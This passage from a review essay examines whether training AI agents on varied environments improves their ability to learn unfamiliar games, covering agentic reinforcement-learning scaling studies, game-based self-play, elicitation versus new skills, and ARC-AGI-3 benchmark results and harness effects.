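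This is some of the clearest evidence that varied training helps later learning, but it comes from one training run and five held-out games. Onoda and colleagues had also looked at those games while developing the experiment's practice method. The games are simple and have no random events, so the result may not carry over to commercial games.

Better predictions do not necessarily make a better player. Onoda and colleagues combined WARC with a simple explorer that tries the action with the most novel predicted result. With WARC updating during play, the explorer's score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards finishing levels in few actions. Without those updates, it rose only to 0.18. Perfect predictions would have raised it only to 1.39, because the explorer looks for novelty and has no information about the goal.

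An agent can also adapt to a new game without updating its weights. REGENT, another system that Luo and colleagues describe, has a pretrained network and a store of demonstrations from the new game. It looks up situations similar to the current one and uses the actions taken there. This is quick, but someone who can already play the new game has to provide the demonstrations. The method can also fail when the current situation looks like a stored one but a rule or goal has changed.

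Onoda and colleagues also tried giving WARC a memory of earlier frames in place of weight updates. This version averaged only 24.0% accuracy, although it matched the original once its weights could change too. AdA adapted well through memory alone, but it trained on a vast range of tasks and earned rewards for improving between attempts. WARC's memory version learned only to predict frames from 16 or 17 games. Either difference could explain why memory alone worked better for AdA.

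### Imitation, rewards and the missing comparison

These agents learn mostly by imitation or from task rewards, neither of which directly rewards learning a new game. WARC's pretraining rewards accurate predictions on its training games, but not how well it later learns others. Pretraining on more games still made it better at learning new ones, at least when they came from the same collection. This is good evidence for supporters of scale and diversity.

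The evidence is less favourable to these agents in environments very different from their training games. It is consistent with the view that training must reward flexibility directly, but it doesn't show that doing so would work. None of these studies compares a network scored before practice with one scored after practice.

The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. WARC makes 20 updates after every step, so 1,000 steps of practice involve 20,000 updates. A method like MAML would have to calculate how the starting weights affect the result of all 20,000 updates, and repeat this for every game in every round of training. Researchers would probably have to use much shorter practice periods or a network that adapts through memory.

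Imitation is also a weak way to teach adaptation because recordings of skilled play contain few examples of someone working out unfamiliar rules. NitroGen's data depend on software that displays a player's gamepad. Most of this software originally served speedrunners, who practise a game until they can finish it as fast as possible, though it has since spread to casual players. Recordings of people's first hours with a game would contain more examples of learning, but to learn from them, a network would need to see enough of the past to connect a player's early mistakes with later improvements.

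*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* comes closer to rewarding adaptation without a special objective. During reinforcement learning, its model receives only images, timing information, a record of its own actions, and a general instruction to discover the controls and make progress. A model that works out the controls early in an attempt has more time to score points, so the ordinary reward favours experimenting. But the 395 training games stay the same, so the model can also raise its score by memorising each game's controls.

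## Language-model agents trained across many environments

An obvious way to discourage memorising is to keep adding training environments, and language-model developers now do this far beyond games. Their agents fix software, browse websites and operate phone apps, and every code repository, website or app can be another training environment.

### The training recipe

Training has two main stages. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks with outcomes that software can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a bug report that comes with tests. Han and colleagues wanted to reverse this order. Between the two stages, many developers add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples.

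A common method for the reinforcement learning, called GRPO, works as follows:

1. The software draws a task and an environment in which to do it.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, often eight. In each one it writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result, and continues.
3. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The software compares each score with the group's average, then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so.

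If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the task. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and less than 1% for one it solves once in a thousand. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the model already solves sometimes, much like the curriculum that Rutherford and colleagues designed to do this.

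Building the environments is a large part of the work. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides an environment into four parts: tools, tasks, a rule for how the environment responds, and a reward. Its system offers 5,571 tools from 204 applications and can inject failures such as timeouts. Software can check whether an agent called the tools in the right format and order, but whether it did the whole job well is a matter of judgement, so three language models vote on it.

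This recipe mostly uses task objectives. The reinforcement learning maximises average success over a collection of tasks, and the score does not measure performance on any others. However, reinforcement learning also rewards some adaptation, as pretraining does. Only the final result of an attempt is scored, so a model in an unfamiliar repository can spend its first steps reading files and running the tests without penalty. This resembles the practice objective, except that the practice happens within the attempt. As with the browser games, though, training rewards exploration only while the environments keep changing.

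*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team, adds another training signal. Its models learn from more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software to predict how an environment will respond to an action, such as which error message will follow a command. The team found that training an agent this way before reinforcement learning improved its results on seven benchmarks. This approach is close to the world modelling that Goldfeder and colleagues favour, although these models still predict every token.

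### Worlds, variants and tasks

If changing environments push a model to explore, adding environments should help it more than adding tasks in existing ones. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* on several language models, mainly Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights. They separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task-environment pairing. When they varied environments or tasks, every run used 256,000 pairings, eight attempts at each and 1,000 weight updates, so the variety changed while the amount of training stayed almost the same.

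They converted the success rate $p$ on test tasks into an error, $L = -\ln p$, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the quantity being varied and $L_\infty$ is the error that remains however large $D$ gets. Each doubling of $D$ multiplies the rest of the error by $2^{-\alpha}$, so a larger exponent $\alpha$ means faster improvement. With the 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and code, the exponent was 0.41 ± 0.03 for environments, 0.26 ± 0.02 for tasks and 0.11 ± 0.02 for attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that He and colleagues report.

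"Environment" covers several kinds of variation, which they then separated:

| Level | What varies | Example | Exponent | Reduction in the reducible error per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Problem or starting state | A new issue in the same repository | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 5% |
| Structure | Tools, the form of the state, the effects of actions, or the checker | A Python tool that keeps variables between steps, or one that forgets them | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 18% |
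| World | The repository, app or website itself | A repository the agent has not trained on | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 26% |

The structure figure combines software repair, websites and apps. In mathematics and code, where the only environment is a Python tool, the exponent for structure was 0.41. Content and task are not clearly separate, since a new issue in the same repository also counts as a new task. Tasks have a much higher exponent than content.

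The most informative experiment kept the total number of environments at 64 while increasing the number of repositories and reducing the number of variants of each. The first setup had one repository in 64 structural variants, the next had two repositories in 32 variants each, and so on. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, with 95% intervals from three training runs.

| Subject | 1 world, 64 variants | 2 worlds, 32 variants | 4 worlds, 16 variants | 8 worlds, 8 variants |
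|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 18.0 ± 0.4 | 22.4 ± 0.3 | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 26.1 ± 0.6 |
| Apps and tools | 28.1 ± 0.2 | 32.8 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 0.3 | 36.5 ± 0.4 |
| Websites | 24.0 ± 0.5 | 28.5 ± 0.4 | 31.3 ± 0.5 | Not possible (5 sites) |

With the same amount of training, every swap towards more environments helped. He et al. state that no intervals overlap, but the last two printed intervals for software repair overlap by a tenth of a point, which may be due to rounding.

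Software repair is the cleanest of the three tests because none of its 12 repositories was among the 11 used for training, although Qwen3's pretraining data may have included them, since they are public. The website test tasks came from the same five sites as the training tasks, so adding a site to the training also made it more similar to the test. Each app test task required at least one unfamiliar app but could also involve familiar ones.

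The gains also shrank quickly. Going from one repository to two added 4.4 points, while going from four to eight added 0.9. Each doubling halves the number of variants, so the benefit must eventually run out, and it may have nearly done so by eight repositories.

The fitted exponents are more doubtful than the swap, because they agree poorly with success rates elsewhere in the paper. In a preliminary test of the 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and code, increasing the number of environments from 64 to 512 raised success from 28.1% to 31.5%. With an exponent of 0.41, success would have risen above 50%. Different settings for tasks and attempts could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

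The variety of environments also affected how useful other data were. With few environments, adding tasks had almost no benefit. Generated environments can help make up for a shortage of real ones, up to a point. With the total amount of data fixed, success was 5% lower than with real data alone when there were about 9.4 generated environments for each real one. The same drop occurred at a ratio of 3.4 for generated tasks and only 1.4 for attempts generated by the model itself. According to He and colleagues, the ratios differ because an interpreter checks a generated program every time it runs, whereas a model's own attempts repeat its existing biases.

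They then used the fitted formulas to divide a training budget, and tested the result on a larger model with four times the computation of any run in the fit. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% ± 1.6% and measured 51.3% ± 1.4%. With the same budget, spending nearly everything on repeated attempts gave 42.9% ± 1.3%, and dividing the data equally among environments, tasks and attempts gave 47.3% ± 1.5%. The plan required 500 environments, but the generator could make only 384 with different structures, so the other 116 reused structures in other worlds.

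He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, not their values, and don't claim that any of the fitted relations continue past the measured ranges. They tested one to eight worlds, or up to eleven in one additional test, and no model above 32 billion weights. They warn that the best way to divide a budget may be different for the largest models. Cost could also reverse their advice, because new worlds are the best purchase only up to about $40 each, and a repository with working tests plausibly costs more.

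Within those limits, the study supports the reply from scale and diversity. Agents trained with an ordinary reward for success did better in unfamiliar repositories when their training repositories were more varied. The gains shrank from the first doubling onwards, so there was no sign of a threshold like the one in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments. But every run rewarded success on the task at hand, so the study can't show whether a reward for adaptation would have worked better.

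### Training on a few games

Some researchers have instead trained on one, two or three very simple games and tested on something else. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model on single games without telling it the rules. The model keeps a written rulebook and a list of strategies, which it revises every five games. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Because the notes carry over between games, a model that uses them well wins more often. This training is closer to the practice objective than the usual recipe is.

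On a small Minesweeper board with three mines, the trained model won 53.5% of games, compared with 25.8% for the original model when it was given the rules. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, the trained model won 97.3%, compared with 78.9%. On new layouts, its win rates in both games fell by only three or four percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then tested the model trained on FrozenLake on Minesweeper, letting it update its notes but keeping its weights fixed. It won 46.9% of games, so training on FrozenLake was apparently almost as useful as training on Minesweeper itself. Wang and colleagues also report successful transfer from Minesweeper to FrozenLake.

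This comparison may overstate the effect of the training. The original model played without keeping notes, so the 21-point gain combines the effects of the notes and the training. Giving the original model the same notebook would separate them. The model's pretraining text also almost certainly included explanations of Minesweeper, so it didn't start from nothing.

Training on games can also improve performance on tests that aren't games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having each one play both sides of noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), so its opponent improved along with it.

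One side may have an advantage, such as the first move, which would make a raw win or loss misleading. The software therefore keeps a running average $b$ of the results for each role in each game, and trains the model on the difference between its result $R$ and that average:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player's results average 0.3, a win (1) counts as 0.7 and a loss (−1) as −1.3. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning and their test scores fell.

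Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they also trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
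| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The gains are large for the three base models, which had not been through the later stages of the recipe, and small for the other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, did something similar with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also takes images. They gave it positions from the game Snake and asked for the best and worst moves. They also showed it two views of an object and asked whether it had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model received a reward for each correct answer. After training on both tasks, its scores changed as follows:

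| Test | Original model | After game training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about scenes of simple 3D objects | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| College-level questions in six disciplines | 45.7% | 47.7% |

Some of the comparisons behind the paper's headline results are weak. The game-trained model beat one trained on mathematics by 28.7 points in geometry, but mainly because the mathematics model scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests. The original model scored 45.6% on that test, so the mathematics model probably gave its answers in the wrong form. Xie and colleagues also report that the total score over seven Atari games nearly doubled, from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman, which awards points in large numbers, accounted for 700 of the 998 added points. The Breakout score fell from 9 to 0, and Pong did not improve.

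The training also involved some mathematics, because the Snake prompts included advice such as calculating distances on the grid to find the nearest apple. A model trained on Snake alone averaged 62.3% over the first three kinds of test with such advice and 59.5% without it. The original model averaged 49.1%, so the advice explains only a small part of the gain.

### New skill or elicited skill

Surprisingly, training on Snake improved a model's geometry. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a general skill it lacked, or it may have made the model more likely to use a skill that it had acquired in pretraining but used unreliably. If most gains come from eliciting existing skills, adding environments will make agents more dependable, but their abilities will still depend heavily on their pretraining data.

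Reinforcement learning can create skills, since the agents in XLand started with random weights. The dispute is about what a fairly short run of it does to a model already trained on a large part of what people have written.

The results in *SPIRAL* are good evidence for elicitation. Training on poker alone raised the smallest model's average score from 34.0 to 43.4, nine tenths of the gain from training on all three games. The poker game has only three cards, so it can't teach much mathematics, but it can reward a model for working through the possibilities before it answers. Models that had already learned to do this gained little from the games.

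The game results support the same conclusion. The base model won an average of 18.7% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older commercial model, across the three training games and three others. It did worse than random play at noughts and crosses and at poker, probably because it often failed to give a legal move. After self-play on the three training games, it won 59.5%. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this game training. General training in how to respond could therefore have produced most of the apparent gain in playing skill.

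Xie and colleagues' largest gain has a similar explanation. On arithmetic about 3D scenes, training on Snake and rotation raised the score from 54.9% to 81.7%, but three models that other groups had trained on other reasoning problems scored between 79.3% and 83.4%. Since such different training led to nearly the same score, it probably brought out an ability the original model already had. Xie and colleagues also cite experiments in which models improved at mathematics after training with random rewards, which can't have taught them mathematics.

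Random rewards did not work in the game experiments, however. The Snake model trained with random moves marked as correct averaged 49.4%, almost the same as the original model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse, and training against a fixed opponent stopped helping once the model had found the opponent's weaknesses. The reward therefore has to carry real information, but we would also expect this if the reward selected the more careful of the model's existing habits.

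Differences between games are better evidence of new skill. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while the rotation task helped most with angles and lengths. If games merely taught a model to think before answering, the choice of game should matter less. Liu and colleagues' specialists also differed at Pig Dice, which none of them had trained on. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its games against the other two, and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. But all three beat Gemini at Pig Dice at least 97% of the time, so the difference between them may matter less than it seems.

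Success rose from 18.0% to 26.1% when He and colleagues swapped one training repository for eight and kept the amount of training equal. This also counts against pure elicitation, because if reinforcement learning only activated an existing habit, one repository should do almost as well as eight. However, a model trained in a single repository may pick up local shortcuts that interfere with skills it already has, and more repositories would prevent this without teaching anything new.

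Training on simple games seems to raise mathematics scores mostly by drawing out abilities the model already had, though it also seems to teach some specific skills. The case that training teaches new skills is stronger for long tasks in many environments, where the model has to combine actions in ways that rarely appear in its pretraining text.

Researchers can test more directly whether training added an ability or elicited an existing one by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it has made an existing ability more reliable. If the original model fails every time in a very large number of attempts and the trained model succeeds, elicitation is a poor explanation. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for this test because a model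 that guesses enough times will eventually pick the right answer.

The distinction matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. The original model was capable of every step, but no user would have said that it could do the task. GRPO could not have trained it on the whole task from the start, because a group of eight attempts would almost never include a success. The model would have to learn from shorter or easier tasks first, so the choice of training tasks can determine whether a skill ever appears, even when pretraining has supplied all its parts.

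## Large pretrained models on games that are new to them

If later training mostly draws out skills from pretraining, a large model should already have many of the skills it needs for an unfamiliar game. Its training data describes thousands of games, and developers have rewarded it for finding its way around many repositories, websites and apps. Researchers can test this prediction by giving the model a new game without training it on that game. Supporters of scale expect scores on such games to rise as models' other abilities improve, whereas *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* predicted that scores on complex games would barely improve.

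### The claim of almost certain failure

Julian Togelius, who argued in 2016 for methods that work across many games, was pessimistic about current AI in a 2026 paper with several colleagues. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their prediction of "almost certain failure" when a language model plays a game it has not seen.

*Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from NYU Tandon, the engineering school of Togelius's university, gives their reasons. Reinforcement learning agents overfit to the games they train on, and changing the colours or positions on the screen can ruin their play. Planning programs, like those for chess and Go, carry over better to new games, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models learn from text and have little experience of game states and actions. When one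 does well at a famous game, it often relies on software built for that game to interpret the screen, manage the model's memory and carry out its moves, and it performs much worse without that software.

The paper also compares how much practice people and machines need. According to Popular Science, an agent that learns from a reward for curiosity may need four million keyboard inputs to finish a game, or about 37 hours of play at 30 inputs a second. People usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. But as Togelius and his colleagues acknowledge, designers build games around human intuition and common sense, so people start with an advantage, as they did in the comparison with AdA. The figures show that learning a game from scratch is slow, which supporters of scale would readily accept.

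Programming looks like a counterexample, since language models do it well and few people would call it a narrow skill. Togelius and his colleagues reply that coding is a sort of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests, and that models have mastered it because they trained on it extensively. This is a fair description of the training, but skill at coding, unlike skill at chess, is useful in other games. A program can represent the rules of any game that runs on a computer, so a model that codes well can use code to work out other games, and some agents now do.

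They propose testing whether a model can win the top 100 games on Steam (the largest shop for PC games) or Apple's App Store without having trained on any of them, and with only as much playing time as a person would need. They say researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this challenge.

The test has an advantage over generated worlds because players' purchases determine which tasks it includes, and no single designer's language limits them. But it would be hard to run as stated. Popular games have wikis, guides and recorded playthroughs, so a strict ban on earlier training would exclude almost every large language model. Using games in their first week on sale would partly solve this. Someone would also have to decide what counts as winning an open-ended game, and at ten hours per game, a single run would take 1,000 hours of play.

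### Tests on invented and adapted games

In *Measuring General Intelligence*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided familiar games by having a language model invent new ones. The model described each game in ordinary language and then programmed it. Reinforcement learning agents learned each game by playing against themselves. Other language models then played against these agents, using prompts that gave the rules, the state of the board and the legal moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 9% of their games. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31 to 36%.

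A model can understand a game and still lose to an opponent that has practised it thousands of times. The models also received the rules, so they didn't have to discover them. Still, the gap between the two groups was an early sign that language models might not always do poorly on new games.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025, with Togelius as a co-author) adapted the General Video Game AI contest for language models. The games are written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), in which a short text file lists the kinds of object, what happens when they touch, and how the player wins or loses. Researchers can write new games quickly, so they can always make more to test models on. The models saw each scene as a grid of text characters and played without any training on the games. They made persistent errors in spatial reasoning and basic planning, and prompts that spelled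 out positions helped only partly. Togelius said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them," in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, an interview about updating a seven-year-old benchmark, presumably this one.

Some of these errors may come from presenting the map as text. On a map 20 characters wide, the square above the player is 21 characters earlier in the text, counting the line break, while the square to the left is only one character earlier. A person looking at the map sees both as neighbours. A model may therefore play badly because it misreads the map, even if it could have worked out the rules.

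*AI GameStore* (2026) comes closer to the test that Togelius and his colleagues propose. Its 100 games are standardised versions of games from the top charts of Steam and the App Store, made by language models with human help. Seven models that can interpret images played short episodes of each. Even the best scored below 10% of the human average on most games. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world works, and they took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

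A low score of this kind can result from very different failures. Suppose a game awards a point for each obstacle cleared and people average 40 points. A model that clears three obstacles before crashing scores 7.5% of the human average, even though it has learned the aim and most of the controls. In a puzzle game where people also average 40 points, a score of three might mean that the model never learned the main rule. The episodes were also too short to show how well a model would play after ten hours.

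Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, got much better results on VGDL games. They compared eight Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models with 32 people who had learned the games in a brain scanner. Neither group received the rules. The software gave the models object positions as text and replaced revealing names such as "key" with colours, so the models had to find out what each object did. At each step, a model saw the full history of the game and its own earlier reasoning.

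People solved 75% of the levels. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65%, while the smallest Qwen model solved 11%. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, solved 28% after training on each level separately. The reasoning models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the reinforcement learning agents needed far more.

The models did worse when they had to win the same level again. People took a median of 32 steps to win again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models replayed their first winning route exactly, including its detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

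Botos and colleagues attribute the limited success of earlier VGDL tests to older models and to prompts that put the whole game into a single question at every step. If they are right, some of the early failures came from the way researchers connected models to games. Their own comparison of models with people is inexact, because the models received general hints about grid games and had no time limit, whereas people had 60 seconds per level. The twelve games were also two sets of six that shared five titles, so they were less varied than twelve separate titles would be.

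### ARC-AGI-3

The most prominent test on unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026 and which supplied the games that WARC learned to predict. Each game has several levels. On each turn, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, with no time limit. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, infer how the game works, guess what counts as success and plan a way to reach it. The designers tried to make the games require no prior knowledge beyond basic notions that everyone shares, such as objects and simple geometry.

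The score depends on whether a model finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that needs many more actions than this gets less credit for the level. Because the baseline excludes people who gave up, it may reflect better play than the average person's. The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can use any amount of computation to choose each action without affecting its score.

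ARC Prize calculates the main results on games that it doesn't publish. The best results rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (as later rescored) | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
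| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The list doesn't label the harness for each row. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, so the later scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before, and credits strong logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that the model translated the puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. GPT-6 Astra went further and kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the length of each mechanism, the coordinates of each control and the order of its remaining moves.

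With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally needs about as few actions as a person, though ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The finding weakens the claim that machines need far more practice than people, at least for a model that has already had an enormous amount of training.

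Models with equal scores on another test could score very differently on these games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that show examples of a rule and require no exploration. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Differences in the harness might explain part of the gap, but a model can apparently be very good at inferring a rule from prepared examples without being able to find one by experimenting. Pretraining on varied text may develop the first ability much more reliably than the second.

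### The contribution of the harness

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

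| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same throughout, so the differences within each row come from what the model could remember. More thinking mostly helped with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, where the model beat the best Standard result by 34 points even with reasoning turned off. That setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came from keeping more of the game's history. AdA's developers and Kirsch and colleagues also found that memory was essential for learning within a task, although they compared different kinds of network.

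Better memory also made the tests cheaper. On games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter was about 3.66 times faster overall and used 49% fewer tokens. With the Standard harness, the cost fell from $49,791 with no reasoning to $26,098 at maximum reasoning effort, perhaps because a model that reasons less needs more turns to make progress.

ARC Prize and OpenAI had already disagreed about this. After Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%, could beat it with OpenAI's latest programming interface and two additional settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the reply from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence the benchmark follows. He ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings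 that any customer can use, even though they make it harder to compare companies, provided everyone reports the settings and the cost.

This is a reasonable rule, and it is relevant to Togelius and his colleagues' complaint about game-specific software. Compaction helps a model keep track of a game but contains no knowledge of any game. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a product can do, while the Standard score is better for comparing models. Even the Standard score is more than a hundred times the best result at the benchmark's release.

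### How new the games were

A game that isn't in a model's training data can still be very similar to games that are. ARC Prize has published 25 of its games, and *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports results on them separately because people have discussed them so widely that models may know them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports over a million plays of the benchmark and describes downloading the logs of public runs, which include the models' reasoning and which a developer could train on. The unpublished games used for the main scores are better protected, but they have the same format, controls and puzzle style as the published ones.

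Developers could also generate thousands of games in the same style and use them for reinforcement learning. AI companies seldom publish a full list of their training environments, so outsiders can only look for indirect signs of this. The Decoder reports one such sign: Opus 5 improved less on a private set of puzzles based on The Witness, a video game in which players work out the rules of line-drawing puzzles from examples, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement in exploration, because line-drawing puzzles require much less exploration.

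Which explanation is correct matters a great deal to the dispute over training objectives. If a company trained its model on thousands of similar puzzles, a score near 100% would, like success on unseen Procgen levels, show that the model had learned a family of tasks, which in Ngo's terms is a task-based ability. If the model had trained only on text, code and ordinary software tasks, the same score would be strong evidence for the reply from scale and diversity.

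No game can be completely new to a pretrained model. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* uses 20 unpublished families of games for its main test, but acknowledges that the models already know the ideas behind them, such as finding a path, matching, and parity (whether a number is odd or even). People bring the same ideas to a new puzzle. A fair test would therefore combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and would include games from several designers who hadn't seen one another's work.

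### Writing a program of the rules

Astra's notes were a partial model of each game. Some agents go further and write a program that behaves like the game, usually as follows:

1. The agent tries some actions and records what the screen showed before and after each one.
2. A language model writes a program that takes a game state and an action and returns the next state.
3. Software runs the program on every recorded action and lists the cases in which its prediction was wrong.
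4. The language model corrects the program, and the software checks it again.
5. Once the program reproduces the whole record, a search algorithm uses it to look for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
6. The agent carries out the plan. If the game does something the program didn't predict, the agent adds this to the record and returns to the second step.

Nicola Dainese and colleagues called such programs code world models in 2024. They guided a language model as it wrote and repaired the code, using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising attempts more than others. An agent called Twin also writes and tests a program that encodes the game's rules.

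ARC Prize saw Astra do something similar without being told to build any particular tool. In a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model run its own code, Astra wrote a board parser, a game model and a planner for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened.

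The method suits ARC-AGI-3 because a program can simulate actions in memory without affecting the agent's score. With four possible actions, there are about 17 million sequences of 12 actions, and trying them in the game would ruin the score. The program rarely has to simulate them all. If only the position of one piece on a 20×20 grid changes, there are 400 states, and a search that never visits a state twice will find the shortest route quickly. ARC Prize warns that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so results from PRO-LONG measure the model and its tools together.

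A program that fits the record can still be wrong. Suppose a key has opened every door so far and all of those doors were red. "Keys open doors" and "keys open red doors" both fit the record, and the agent can't tell which is right until it tries the key on a door of another color. This is the problem of unseen labels from the no-free-lunch theorems, and the agent needs some preference among programs to choose between them. Language models get one from pretraining, which includes a great deal of code written by game developers. The program also can't reveal a goal that the agent has never reached. WARC's explorer had the same difficulty, but pretraining gives a language model at least some information about what the goals of games usually are.

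EMPA, an older agent that Botos and colleagues used for comparison, shows how much of this depends on a suitable language for the rules. It infers the rules of a VGDL game by weighing possible rules against what it observes, then plans by simulating the results. It solved 64% of levels, almost as many as the best reasoning model, and took a median of only 34 steps for a repeat win. But people had given it a list of everything that can happen in a VGDL game. It could not represent a game about bargaining, whereas a model that writes ordinary code could try to.

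A model that has mastered coding can write a simulator for a game that is new to it. This counts against Togelius and his colleagues, who argue that planning needs a simulator, which a new game doesn't provide, and that coding is one well-specified game among others. The model must still be able to express the game in a reasonably short program, which is practical for a grid puzzle but not for a 3D game with complicated physics and thousands of objects.

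### Games that keep running

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, most popular video games keep running while the player thinks. At 30 frames a second, a model that thinks for ten seconds misses 300 frames. The frames it does receive can also be hard to use. For example, a single image of a character in mid-air doesn't show how high it has jumped or whether it is going up or down.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by about two thirds, from 52.1 to 17.6, when games kept running while it thought instead of pausing. We can't tell from this drop whether the model understood the games, but to a person watching, its play would look much like incompetence. AI GameStore found that models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, which points to the same problem with slowness.

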